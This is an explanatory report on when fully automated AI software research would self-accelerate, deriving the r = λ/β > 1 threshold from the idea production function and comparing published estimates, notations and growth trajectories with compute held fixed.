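# The threshold condition for self-accelerating automated software research

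## The feedback loop and the model of research behind it

Companies can improve their AI systems by buying more computing hardware or by finding better software, meaning training methods, data, code and model designs that get more out of the hardware they already own. People have done most of the software research so far, with growing help from AI systems. If AI systems did all of it, better software would supply more research labour, which would improve the software further. Economists and AI forecasters have asked whether this feedback loop would speed up, hold steady or run down if nobody added any chips. Their standard answer depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1.

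### Software efficiency and automated researchers

Compute is the processing capacity of computer chips. Software efficiency, written A, is the amount of useful AI output that a fixed amount of compute yields, so doubling A doubles the output. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) illustrates this with Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Between 2013 and 2024, its developers repeatedly found ways to reach the same playing strength with less compute.

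Language models have improved in the same way, and much faster than most technologies. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms had by 2026 cut the computation needed to train a model to GPT-2's text-prediction score by a factor of 700. Training efficiency therefore doubled about nine and a half times in seven years, or about once every nine months. The computation needed to run a model does not necessarily fall at the same rate.

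Now suppose AI research is fully automated, so that it no longer needs human labour. Once A has doubled, chips that run one automated researcher on today's software will run two, or one at twice the speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. At the current pace of efficiency improvement, the automated workforce would then grow a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

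Hardware has a feedback loop too, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. But new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost at once. This difference explains the interest in software alone, with compute fixed.

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the argument is about whether growth is linear, exponential or hyperbolic. A quantity that stands at 100 and is rising at 20 a year could follow any of the three. Under linear growth, it keeps rising by 20 a year. Under exponential growth, it rises at a constant 20 percent a year, compounded continuously. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate increases with the level; in the simplest case, doubling the level doubles the percentage rate.

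| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 120 | 122 | 125 |
| 2 | 140 | 149 | 167 |
| 3 | 160 | 182 | 250 |
| 4 | 180 | 223 | 500 |
| 4.9 | 198 | 266 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 272 | no finite value |

After one year the columns are hard to tell apart. The exponential quantity doubles every three and a half years. The hyperbolic one first doubles in two and a half years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into five years. No physical quantity does this, so the equation must stop describing the world by the five-year mark. The useful information is in how the curve behaves before then.

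### The idea production function

Which of these curves the loop follows depends on how research turns effort into progress. The usual equation for this, the idea production function, goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to explain total factor productivity, the part of an economy's output that its quantities of labour and capital do not account for. Economists have since applied it to computing hardware, farming and medicine. For software efficiency it reads:

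(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) E^λ

The left side of the equation is the growth rate of A, the fraction by which software efficiency rises per unit of time. E is research input, the amount of research effort applied per unit of time, by people or by machines. The constant θ sets the overall scale and does not affect whether growth speeds up or slows down. Almost every dispute about the threshold is in some way about the two exponents.

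The parallelism exponent, λ, measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research input at a given moment. If λ were 1, doubling the input would double the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input raises the pace by about 41 percent, and doubling the pace takes four times the input. Added researchers can contribute less than proportionally because they may duplicate each other's work or wait for the same resources, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found this effect to be fairly strong across earlier studies.

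The difficulty exponent, β, measures how fast further improvements get harder to find as A rises. Similarly, a household might halve its electricity bill with new light bulbs and a better refrigerator, but halving it again may require insulating the walls, and a third halving could mean rebuilding the house. With β at 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given research effort achieves. With β at 0.5, each doubling cuts that rate by 29 percent.

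If β is 0, past discoveries make new ones neither harder nor easier, and a research staff of constant size produces exponential growth indefinitely. Paul Romer's 1990 growth model had this property, with λ equal to 1. Jones's version allows β to be positive, in which case a constant staff makes slower and slower progress. Without automation, a constant staff's progress would accelerate only if β were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues note that evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors strongly indicates that β is positive.

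The returns parameter, r = λ/β, is the ratio of the exponents. Its meaning is easiest to see when people do the research and their number grows at a constant rate. Software efficiency, A, can then also grow at a constant rate, but only if the extra researchers exactly offset the rising difficulty. This requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of research input, E, so A grows r times as fast as E. If r is 0.5, research input growing by 10 percent a year sustains growth in A of 5 percent a year. If research input stops growing, growth in A dwindles.

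*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compared research effort with results in fields that included computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. It found that maintaining the same rate of progress in these fields took substantially more research labour over time. Automation matters because software could supply this growing workforce by itself.

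The equation is hard to fit to data, partly because it is unclear whose work to count. A study of chess software could count only the people who work on the leading programs, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The narrower count can grow far faster when a field is young, and the choice changes the estimate of r. Researchers may also credit people with gains that came from bigger experiments. Erdil and colleagues report that often no available measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than assuming that input has no effect (λ = 0). The measures are presumably at fault, since few people would believe that research effort makes no difference, but the result is a reason to treat any single estimate of r with suspicion.

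### Good's argument, and three terms for its conclusion

The question is much older than the equation's use in AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) puts this passage first in a long line of similar claims. In a 2010 version of the argument, the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out a premise that Good had left implicit, the "proportionality thesis" that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

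The premise may be false even if research is fully automated. Suppose that machines do all the research, that doubling A doubles research input, and that λ is 1. If β is 2, doubling A also makes progress four times as hard, so the growth rate falls by half. If β is 0.5, the added difficulty alone would lower the growth rate by 29 percent, but with twice the research input, the growth rate rises by 41 percent. Good's machine exists in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the second, so "unquestionably" was too strong.

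Later writers have given the loop and its possible outcome several names, which they use inconsistently. The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varies most. According to a research note from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, some people apply the phrase to any feedback from AI capabilities into AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that is fully autonomous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the last meaning, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and adds, "We are not there yet." Jack Clark, a co-author, has separately distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies only begins to compound.

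Cunningham and colleagues avoid the phrase as a technical term and instead define "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to keep progress in AI capabilities accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The definition depends on the strength of the feedback and doesn't specify who does the work, so a company could automate everything and see no such acceleration.

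"Intelligence explosion" has a strict sense and a loose one. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, as in the hyperbolic column of the table. Chan and colleagues use it to mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. If automation made progress ten times faster for one year and the pace then decayed, a decade of advances would arrive in a year. That would be an explosion only in the loose sense, and it would not be self-sustaining acceleration after the initial jump. Acceleration can also be self-sustaining without an explosion in the strict sense, if the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date. In this report, the narrower term "software intelligence explosion", which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used in 2025, will mean sustained acceleration of AI progress from software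 improvements alone, with compute fixed.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

No leading company had reported full automation of its AI research by late 2026, but the automated share was rising fast. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, describes how the company tracks this. The share of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues. AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The code share is much higher, but writing code is only part of research.

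OpenAI instead compares human working time with the running time of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been below the human total. An hour of an agent's running time is not necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's work. Over the six months to mid-August, people had intervened to steer the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

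How much all this speeds up progress is harder to establish. METR spent 11 weeks on the question at Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

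Even a reliable estimate that the pace had doubled would not show that r is above 1, because more research input raises the growth rate at any positive λ, however steeply difficulty rises. The value of r matters later, when automation is complete and only better software can add to the research input. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation for the period before full automation and found that the feedback was still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

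It is also unclear when full automation would come. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, and as of September 2026 people there still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. Benjamin Todd projects a faster schedule by extrapolating Anthropic's figures, as presented in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that automation will plausibly be near complete by the end of that year, but the projection rests on a short series of data from a single company.

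## Deriving the condition with fixed compute and full automation

The condition r > 1 comes from a short calculation about a company that has automated all its AI research and adds no more chips. Epoch AI, the research institute that employed Erdil and his co-authors, sets out the calculation in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, state the condition in terms of doublings. Their version is easier to remember but matches the algebra exactly only in special cases.

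### From the research equation to r > 1

The starting point is the idea production function:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) E^λ

Applying the model to AI already requires several assumptions. A single number, A, must represent the quality of software, although software improves in many ways at once. The exponents λ and β must stay constant, even at levels of A far above those in the historical data. Research input, E, must be the only thing that changes A, so researchers must never run short of training data or computing time for experiments.

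Full automation then removes people from E. If AI systems could do the same work as the company's human researchers, keeping those researchers would not change the long-run result, because a fixed human staff would supply a smaller and smaller share of E as the software improved.

The next step links E to A. Epoch AI suggests measuring A as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation yields. If c is the amount of computation that the company's chips perform each month for its automated researchers, the research hours per month are

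E = cA

On this measure, E = cA is true by definition, but the idea production function must then describe progress in A as measured this way. Chan and colleagues point out that the equation follows if better software lets the company run the same AI system on fewer chips. If better software produces more capable systems instead, the equation holds only if research labour rises in proportion to the gain in training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Later models add a conversion exponent, η, to this step, which the basic model sets to 1. The improved systems must also start work immediately, without months of training first.

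Finally, c is constant, because the company adds no chips. It can reserve some of them for its customers, as long as the share stays the same, since this only makes c smaller. Putting cA in place of E gives

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) (cA)^λ = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Better software now affects the growth rate in two opposite ways. It enlarges the automated workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by a factor proportional to A^λ, and it uses up the easier improvements, which divides the growth rate by a factor proportional to A^β. If λ is larger than β, the workforce effect is stronger, so every gain in A raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, A drops out of the right-hand side and the growth rate is constant. If λ is smaller, every gain in A lowers the growth rate.

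Dividing both sides of λ > β by β gives λ/β > 1, or r > 1, provided β is positive. If β were zero or negative, any positive λ would produce acceleration, but the ratio would be undefined or negative.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.1. Each doubling of A raises the growth rate by about 7 percent, so the next doubling takes about 7 percent less time. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 7 percent. The two cases are hard to tell apart over a single doubling, but the difference compounds over many.

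Neither θ nor c appears in the condition, so having more chips makes progress faster but doesn't affect whether it accelerates or slows down. At λ = 0.6, a company with twice its rival's chips improves its software about 52 percent faster at any given level of A, but its progress accelerates only if its rival's does too.

That condition assumes a fixed stock of chips. If revenue from better software also paid for more chips, a lower r would be enough. In an appendix, Erdil and colleagues analyze a comparable case, a simple economy in which capital is the research input and output pays for more capital. Growth there is hyperbolic if r + α exceeds 1, where α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. If α is 0.4, any r above 0.6 is enough. The fixed-compute condition is therefore stricter than the one a growing AI company would face.

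### Counting doublings instead

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. They explain it with a toy model in which one AI system writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two systems, which write two papers a month. The time to the next doubling depends on how many papers it needs.

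Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, so the first three need 2, 6 and 18. The workforce only doubles each time, so these doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three need 2, 3 and 4.5. They take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and progress accelerates. The threshold between the two cases is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

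The value of r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. It is 0.63 in the slowing case, where cumulative research must eventually triple for efficiency to double once, and 1.71 in the accelerating case.

The word "eventually" is needed because the running totals do not triple at first. In the slowing case they are 2, 8 and 26 papers, so the second total is four times the first. These totals exclude the research that produced the model's starting software. If that research counts as one paper, the totals become 1, 3, 9 and 27, which triple every time.

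The algebra contains the same correction. Multiplying the idea production function by A^β and adding up over time gives

A^β = A₀^β + βθ ∫ E^λ dt

where A₀ is software efficiency at the start and the integral sums E^λ over all the time since then. The term A₀^β is the credit for earlier research. Once later research dwarfs it, A^β is simply proportional to the integral.

The integral adds up E^λ, whereas cumulative research input adds up E. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calls the sum of E^λ cumulative research "net of duplication". In the toy model, two systems write exactly twice as many papers as one, so λ is 1 and the two sums are the same. Doubling cumulative input then doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times, which equals r because λ is 1.

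With λ below 1, the timing of research matters. By the usual count, 200 people working for one year provide as much cumulative input as 100 people working for two, but at λ = 0.6 the larger team adds 76 percent as much to A^β because its members get in each other's way more. The number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative input therefore depends on how the research effort was spread over time. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, this number is different for each of the three histories.

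If a research staff stays the same size, doubling its cumulative input also doubles the sum of E^λ. With β = 0.5, this doubles A^0.5, so A quadruples. That is two doublings of A, or 1/β, whatever the value of λ.

If research input grows by 10 percent a year, compounded continuously, for long enough that the starting point no longer matters, cumulative input also grows by 10 percent a year and doubles every 6.9 years. As in the earlier case of a growing human staff, software efficiency A grows λ/β times as fast as research input. It therefore grows by 12 percent a year and doubles 1.2 times in 6.9 years. Economists call a period in which both quantities grow at constant rates a balanced growth path.

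In the automated loop, the software supplies its own research input. Cumulative input, call it C, then rises at the rate cA. Dividing dA/dt by dC/dt removes time from the equation:

dA/dC = θ c^(λ−1) A^(λ−β)

In its solution, A eventually becomes proportional to C raised to the power 1/(1+β−λ). In the example, the exponent is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, so each doubling of cumulative input eventually produces about 1.11 doublings of efficiency.

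| How research input behaves | Doublings of A per doubling of cumulative input | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1/β | 2 | 2 |
| Grows at a constant rate | λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Comes from the software itself | 1/(1+β−λ) | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The three formulas agree in general only if λ is 1. With λ below 1, the constant-staff figure cannot be used to test the threshold, because it is 2 in both columns even though the automated loop slows down in the second. The other two figures always fall on the same side of 1, because 1+β−λ is below 1 exactly when λ is above β. Counting doublings in the automated loop therefore gives the right threshold, even if the number of doublings is not λ/β.

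The informal argument for the threshold works for the same reason. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of a system in which 200 units of past input yield 20 units of output. Reinvesting a tenth of the output adds 2 units, so total input grows by 1 percent. When total input has doubled to 400, growth of 1 percent takes 4 units, so output must have doubled to 40 to supply them. If output has more than doubled, growth is faster than before.

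This argument concerns a feedback loop, so the relevant number is in the bottom row of the table. In a footnote, however, Davidson and colleagues define r by the balanced growth path, where outputs grow by g times r percent if inputs grow by g percent. With λ below 1, the main text and the footnote therefore give different values of r. The two values coincide near r = 1, but the difference matters to anyone who takes an r of 2 or 3 from one definition and uses it in the other.

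Both versions also require each doubling of research work to produce the same number of doublings in efficiency, however efficient the software already is. Eth and Davidson give some reasons to expect this. Researchers tend to find the easier ideas first, and a typical idea improves software by some proportion, such as halving the computation needed for a task. If a field contains many separate problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, equal proportional increases in work should yield roughly equal proportional improvements.

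They also point to manufacturing, where the cost of an item often falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. It is only an analogy, since factories improve partly through practice and the pattern measures production volume rather than research effort. Eth and Davidson accept that the relationship they assume is one of the likelier sources of an error that would overturn their analysis, but they still consider it much more plausible than the main alternatives.

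### The same condition in other notations

Authors write the threshold in several ways, and two of them use the letter r for different quantities. Many growth economists prefer to put the change in A, rather than its growth rate, on the left of the equation:

dA/dt = θ A^φ E^λ, with φ = 1 − β

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this form and derive the condition λ + φ > 1 for when research labour can readily replace the computing power used for experiments. They note that Erdil and colleagues express the same condition as a fraction.

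In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) starts from the general equation dA/dt = kA^r, in which growth is exponential if r is 1 and faster if r is larger. He replaces labour with compute times efficiency, as Epoch AI does, and finds that r = 1 + λ − β. In Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) derive the same exponent, which they call γ, and note that γ > 1 is equivalent to λ/β > 1.

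| Condition | Who uses it | Value at λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | Value at λ = 0.2, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ/β > 1 | Erdil and colleagues, Epoch AI | 1.2 | 2 |
| λ + φ > 1, with φ = 1 − β | Whitfill and Wu | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 + λ − β > 1 | Ord (as r), Shah and colleagues (as γ) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| λ − β > 0 | Chan and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All four conditions are true or false together, but the values are not interchangeable. An r of 1.1 in Ord's sense could correspond to a λ/β of 1.2, 2 or almost anything else above 1, depending on β. Ord's r equals 1 + β(λ/β − 1). The two meanings of r give the same number when β is 1, which makes it easy to miss when they are confused. Below, as before, r means λ/β.

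The last column also shows that a high r need not mean rapid acceleration. Going from the third column to the fourth raises r from 1.2 to 2, yet in both cases the growth rate rises by about 7 percent with each doubling of A, because this increase depends on λ − β, which is the same in both columns. A higher r is an advantage when one measures progress by research instead of by efficiency. Tadepalli shows that each additional 1 percent of cumulative research, net of duplication, changes the growth rate by r − 1 percent, which in the basic model is a gain of 0.2 percent in the third column and 1 percent in the fourth.

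### Reading r from the history of research

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated research loop, so every estimate of r comes from research that people did. The simplest method assumes a balanced growth path and divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input.

Erdil and colleagues apply this to the whole United States economy. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity grew by an average of 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, which puts r at about 0.27. Their more careful statistical fit gives about 0.25.

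The shortcut fails badly for the chess program Stockfish. Its efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its research input by 23 percent, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to 255 measurements of efficiency, they got an r of only about 0.83. If the fitted equation is right, research input growing by 23 percent a year would in the long run sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent, so most of Stockfish's growth could not have continued. The shortcut would be even more misleading for a project with a constant staff, because efficiency would rise while input did not, and the division would make r infinite.

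On a balanced growth path, we can estimate the ratio of the exponents but not either exponent separately. If efficiency and input both grow steadily, a high λ with a high β fits the data as well as a low λ with a low β. In the American data, the two series move so closely together that 66 yearly observations provide only about as much information as three for separating the exponents.

For computer vision software, Erdil and colleagues' 90 percent interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02, while their interval for r runs from 0.82 to 2.42. The threshold depends on r, which has the narrower interval, but the sharpness of any acceleration is far less certain. For example, an r of 1.4 could mean β = 0.25 and λ = 0.35, in which case each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 7 percent. It could also mean β = 2 and λ = 2.8, in which case each doubling raises the growth rate by 74 percent.

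The estimate also depends on how researchers measure efficiency and input. The threshold of 1 applies to efficiency at running AI systems, because this determines how many automated researchers the chips can support. The computer vision data measure training efficiency, and Epoch AI warns that an r above 1 there does not mean quite the same thing. Chan and colleagues observe that "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al.) measures research input by spending, which covers equipment as well as labour. With chips fixed, the automated loop can increase only the labour, so the relevant r is lower than an r based on spending.

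Published values for software lie on both sides of 1. The Stockfish estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which puts it just over one standard error below the threshold. Erdil and colleagues also estimated central values of 1.1 to 3.5 for four other kinds of software, but each is based on a single average rate of progress, and three of the four 90 percent intervals include 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central values for three subfields of AI, cited by Chan and colleagues, range from about 1.2 to 1.9, and two of the three intervals include 1. According to Davidson and colleagues, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden got 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, after adjusting for gains in capability and for limits on computing power for experiments. Most central values are above the threshold. The Stockfish estimate, which has the best data, is below it, but chess programming is doubtful evidence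 about AI research.

Epoch AI doubts that labour was the only driver of these gains. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and progress elsewhere in software may not much reduce the computing power those tests need. Hardware and software have historically improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware let researchers explore more complex algorithms. If so, some of the progress credited to researchers came from growing computing power, and r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. This objection applies especially to the Stockfish estimate, because its measure of research input is the number of test runs that volunteers' computers completed each day.

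Other omissions could make estimates of r too low. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as further training and better software for using tools. Counting them would raise the measured growth of efficiency. Eth and Davidson think that these improvements might as much as double the estimate of r, and that new capabilities might double it again. They then lower their figure to allow for fixed computing power and settle on a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.

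## Growth above, at and below the threshold

Eth and Davidson's range for r, 0.5 to 2, includes both acceleration and slowdown. Solving the equation shows how far apart the two outcomes are and how soon a company could tell them apart. The solutions depend on two quantities. One is the difference between the exponents, ε = λ − β, which is positive exactly when r is above 1. The other is g₀, the growth rate of software efficiency at the moment when research becomes fully automated. With compute fixed, the equation is then

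(dA/dt)/A = g₀ (A/A₀)^ε

where A₀ is efficiency at that moment and g₀ equals θ c^λ A₀^ε. The number of chips affects the result only through g₀.

### The three solutions

It is easiest to follow the growth rate, g, rather than A itself. Since g is proportional to A^ε, a gain of 1 percent in A changes g by about ε percent, so g grows at the rate εg. This makes its reciprocal change at a constant speed:

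1/g = 1/g₀ − εt

The reciprocal of the current growth rate is the time A would take to grow by a factor of about 2.72 if that rate continued. This time gets shorter by a tenth of a month every month if ε is 0.1, stays the same if ε is zero, and gets longer by a tenth of a month every month if ε is −0.1.

**Above the threshold**, a time that keeps shrinking at a constant speed must reach zero on a definite date. Software efficiency follows a hyperbolic curve:

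A = A₀ (1 − εg₀t)^(−1/ε)

Above the threshold, the modelled software level reaches infinity at t = 1/(εg₀), and each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. In the accelerating version of Eth and Davidson's toy model, the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes 75 percent as long as the last. The doublings together take 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8 months, the time given for the asymptote in their report for Forethought, a research organisation.

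Most of the acceleration comes late. The pace of progress is twice its starting value after half the time to the asymptote has passed, ten times after 90 percent and a hundred times after 99 percent. These fractions are the same for every positive ε.

**At the threshold**, ε is zero and the growth rate never changes:

A = A₀ e^(g₀t), with g₀ = θ c^λ

Epoch AI sets this case aside as a "knife-edged scenario", since λ and β would have to be exactly equal. It is still a useful benchmark, and extra chips have their simplest effect here. With both exponents at 0.5, doubling the chips permanently raises the growth rate by 41 percent. If one company doubles its efficiency every six months, a rival with the same starting efficiency but twice the chips doubles its own every 4.2 months. The rival is 18 times as efficient as the first company after five years and about 310 times as efficient after ten.

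**Below the threshold**, ε is negative. Writing δ for β − λ, the solution is

A = A₀ (1 + δg₀t)^(1/δ)

This is a power law, so A eventually grows in proportion to a fixed power of time. The growth rate, g₀/(1 + δg₀t), keeps falling but never reaches zero, and A eventually passes every finite level. Each doubling takes 2^δ times as long as the last. Extra chips now matter less. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, a rival that starts at the same A but has twice the chips pulls ahead, but its lead never exceeds a factor of 16.

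The speed of power-law growth depends on δ. Ord sorts the cases by the exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1 − δ in this report's notation. If δ is 0.5, A eventually grows with the square of time. If δ is 1, growth is linear, and if δ is higher, growth is slower than linear. The table compares a mild slowdown, a mild acceleration and the threshold case. In all three columns, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes six months.

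| | λ = 0.6 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.5 (r = 1) | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 5.6 months | 6 months | 6.4 months |
| 5th doubling | 4.5 months | 6 months | 7.9 months |
| 10th doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 11.2 months |
| 20th doubling | 1.6 months | 6 months | 22.4 months |
| Time for the first 10 doublings | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7.0 years |
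| Time for the first 20 doublings | 5.6 years | 10 years | 20.9 years |
| Time for infinitely many | 7.5 years | never | never |

A company would have trouble telling from the first few doublings whether it was in the first or the last column, because the second doublings differ by less than a month. The difference is obvious by the tenth doubling, when efficiency has risen about a thousandfold. Growth in the last column slows gradually, from roughly 140 percent a year, continuously compounded, to about 18 percent a year half a century later.

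Eth and Davidson work through two cases further from the threshold. They leave out duplication among researchers, so λ is 1, and assume that automation has already sped up research enough for the first doubling to take one month. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency rises about 46-fold in the first twelve months, 4-fold in the next twelve and 2.4-fold in the twelve after that. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the equation gives infinite efficiency within three months.

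Growth exactly at the threshold may be less improbable if people influence the pace of progress. Forethought's report suggests that the public might demand restrictions whenever progress seemed too fast and drop them whenever it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also mentions deliberate policy aimed at steady exponential growth. Both would have to work by changing the amount of research, for example through the number of chips assigned to it, and would not make λ equal to β.

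In the basic model, c must change in proportion to A^(1/r − 1) for the growth rate to stay constant. At r = 1.2, a company would have to withdraw about 11 percent of its research chips each time its software doubled in efficiency. At r = 0.8, it would have to add about 19 percent each time.

### Why the same r can give a different pace

The sharpness of any acceleration depends on λ − β, so a forecast needs more than r. Chan and colleagues illustrate how much this matters with a calculation that uses the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They assume that these values stay constant and that neither compute nor data limits research.

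With ε at 0.39, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31 percent, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. After about 8.5 doublings, the pace is ten times today's, and what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how fast software improvements alone are raising training efficiency. For simplicity, they round up to nine doublings, which take 17 months in total.

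The closed-form solution confirms the figure, with the pace reaching tenfold after 17.1 months. In the same solution, the pace becomes infinite at 19.0 months. The fastest growth in the forecast therefore comes within two months of when the equation certainly fails.

Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.505, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last, and the pace reaches ten times its starting value after 32 months. The next table adds two more pairs of exponents with the same ratio. In every case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

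| λ | β | Each doubling, relative to the last | Doublings until the pace is tenfold | Months until the pace is tenfold | Months until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 8.5 | 17 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 11.9 | 23 | 26 |
| 0.70 | 0.505 | 87% | 17.0 | 32 | 36 |
| 0.35 | 0.25 | 93% | 34.1 | 62 | 69 |

The efficiency gains required for a tenfold increase in pace differ even more than the dates. Software must become about 370 times as efficient in the first row, about 130,000 times in the third and about 18 billion times in the fourth. Since r is 1.39 in all of these rows, knowing r alone is not enough to choose between them.

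All the dates also scale with the length of the first doubling. Cunningham and colleagues' figures for GPT-2 imply an average doubling time of about nine months since 2019. If the first doubling took nine months instead of 4.5, the pace would reach tenfold after 34 months instead of 17. The efficiency of running models may be improving faster than the efficiency of training them. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even the lower figure means the price halved every 3.8 months, though part of the fall came from cheaper hardware. A sudden jump in research input when research is automated would shorten the first doubling and bring every date forward in the same proportion.

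The uncertainty about r is larger still. Chan and colleagues also report Ho and Whitfill's 90 percent intervals, which run from 0.73 to 2.09 in one subfield, from 0.38 to 2.71 in another and from 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. If β stays at 1.01 and r is 0.73, the pace falls to 56 percent of its starting value over 17 months, the time it takes to increase tenfold under the central estimate. If r is 2.09, the pace increases tenfold in under eight months.

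### Why the estimate of λ may be too high

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. This conflicts with the usual assumption that parallel researchers duplicate or obstruct each other's work, which Ord states as λ ≤ 1. The second row of the table shows the fastest acceleration this assumption allows at the same r, where the pace reaches tenfold after 23 months. The central calculation reaches that pace about six months sooner.

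An estimate of λ well above 1 need not mean that researchers help each other that much, since it can arise by chance when steady growth in efficiency and research input leaves λ poorly determined. Erdil and colleagues' fit to productivity in the United States gave a λ of 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, and a β of 5.42, with a standard error of about 2.5. That λ is less than half a standard error above 1, and they could not rule out a value of zero. The estimate of λ was negative in 6 of the 100 simulated datasets they used to check the fit.

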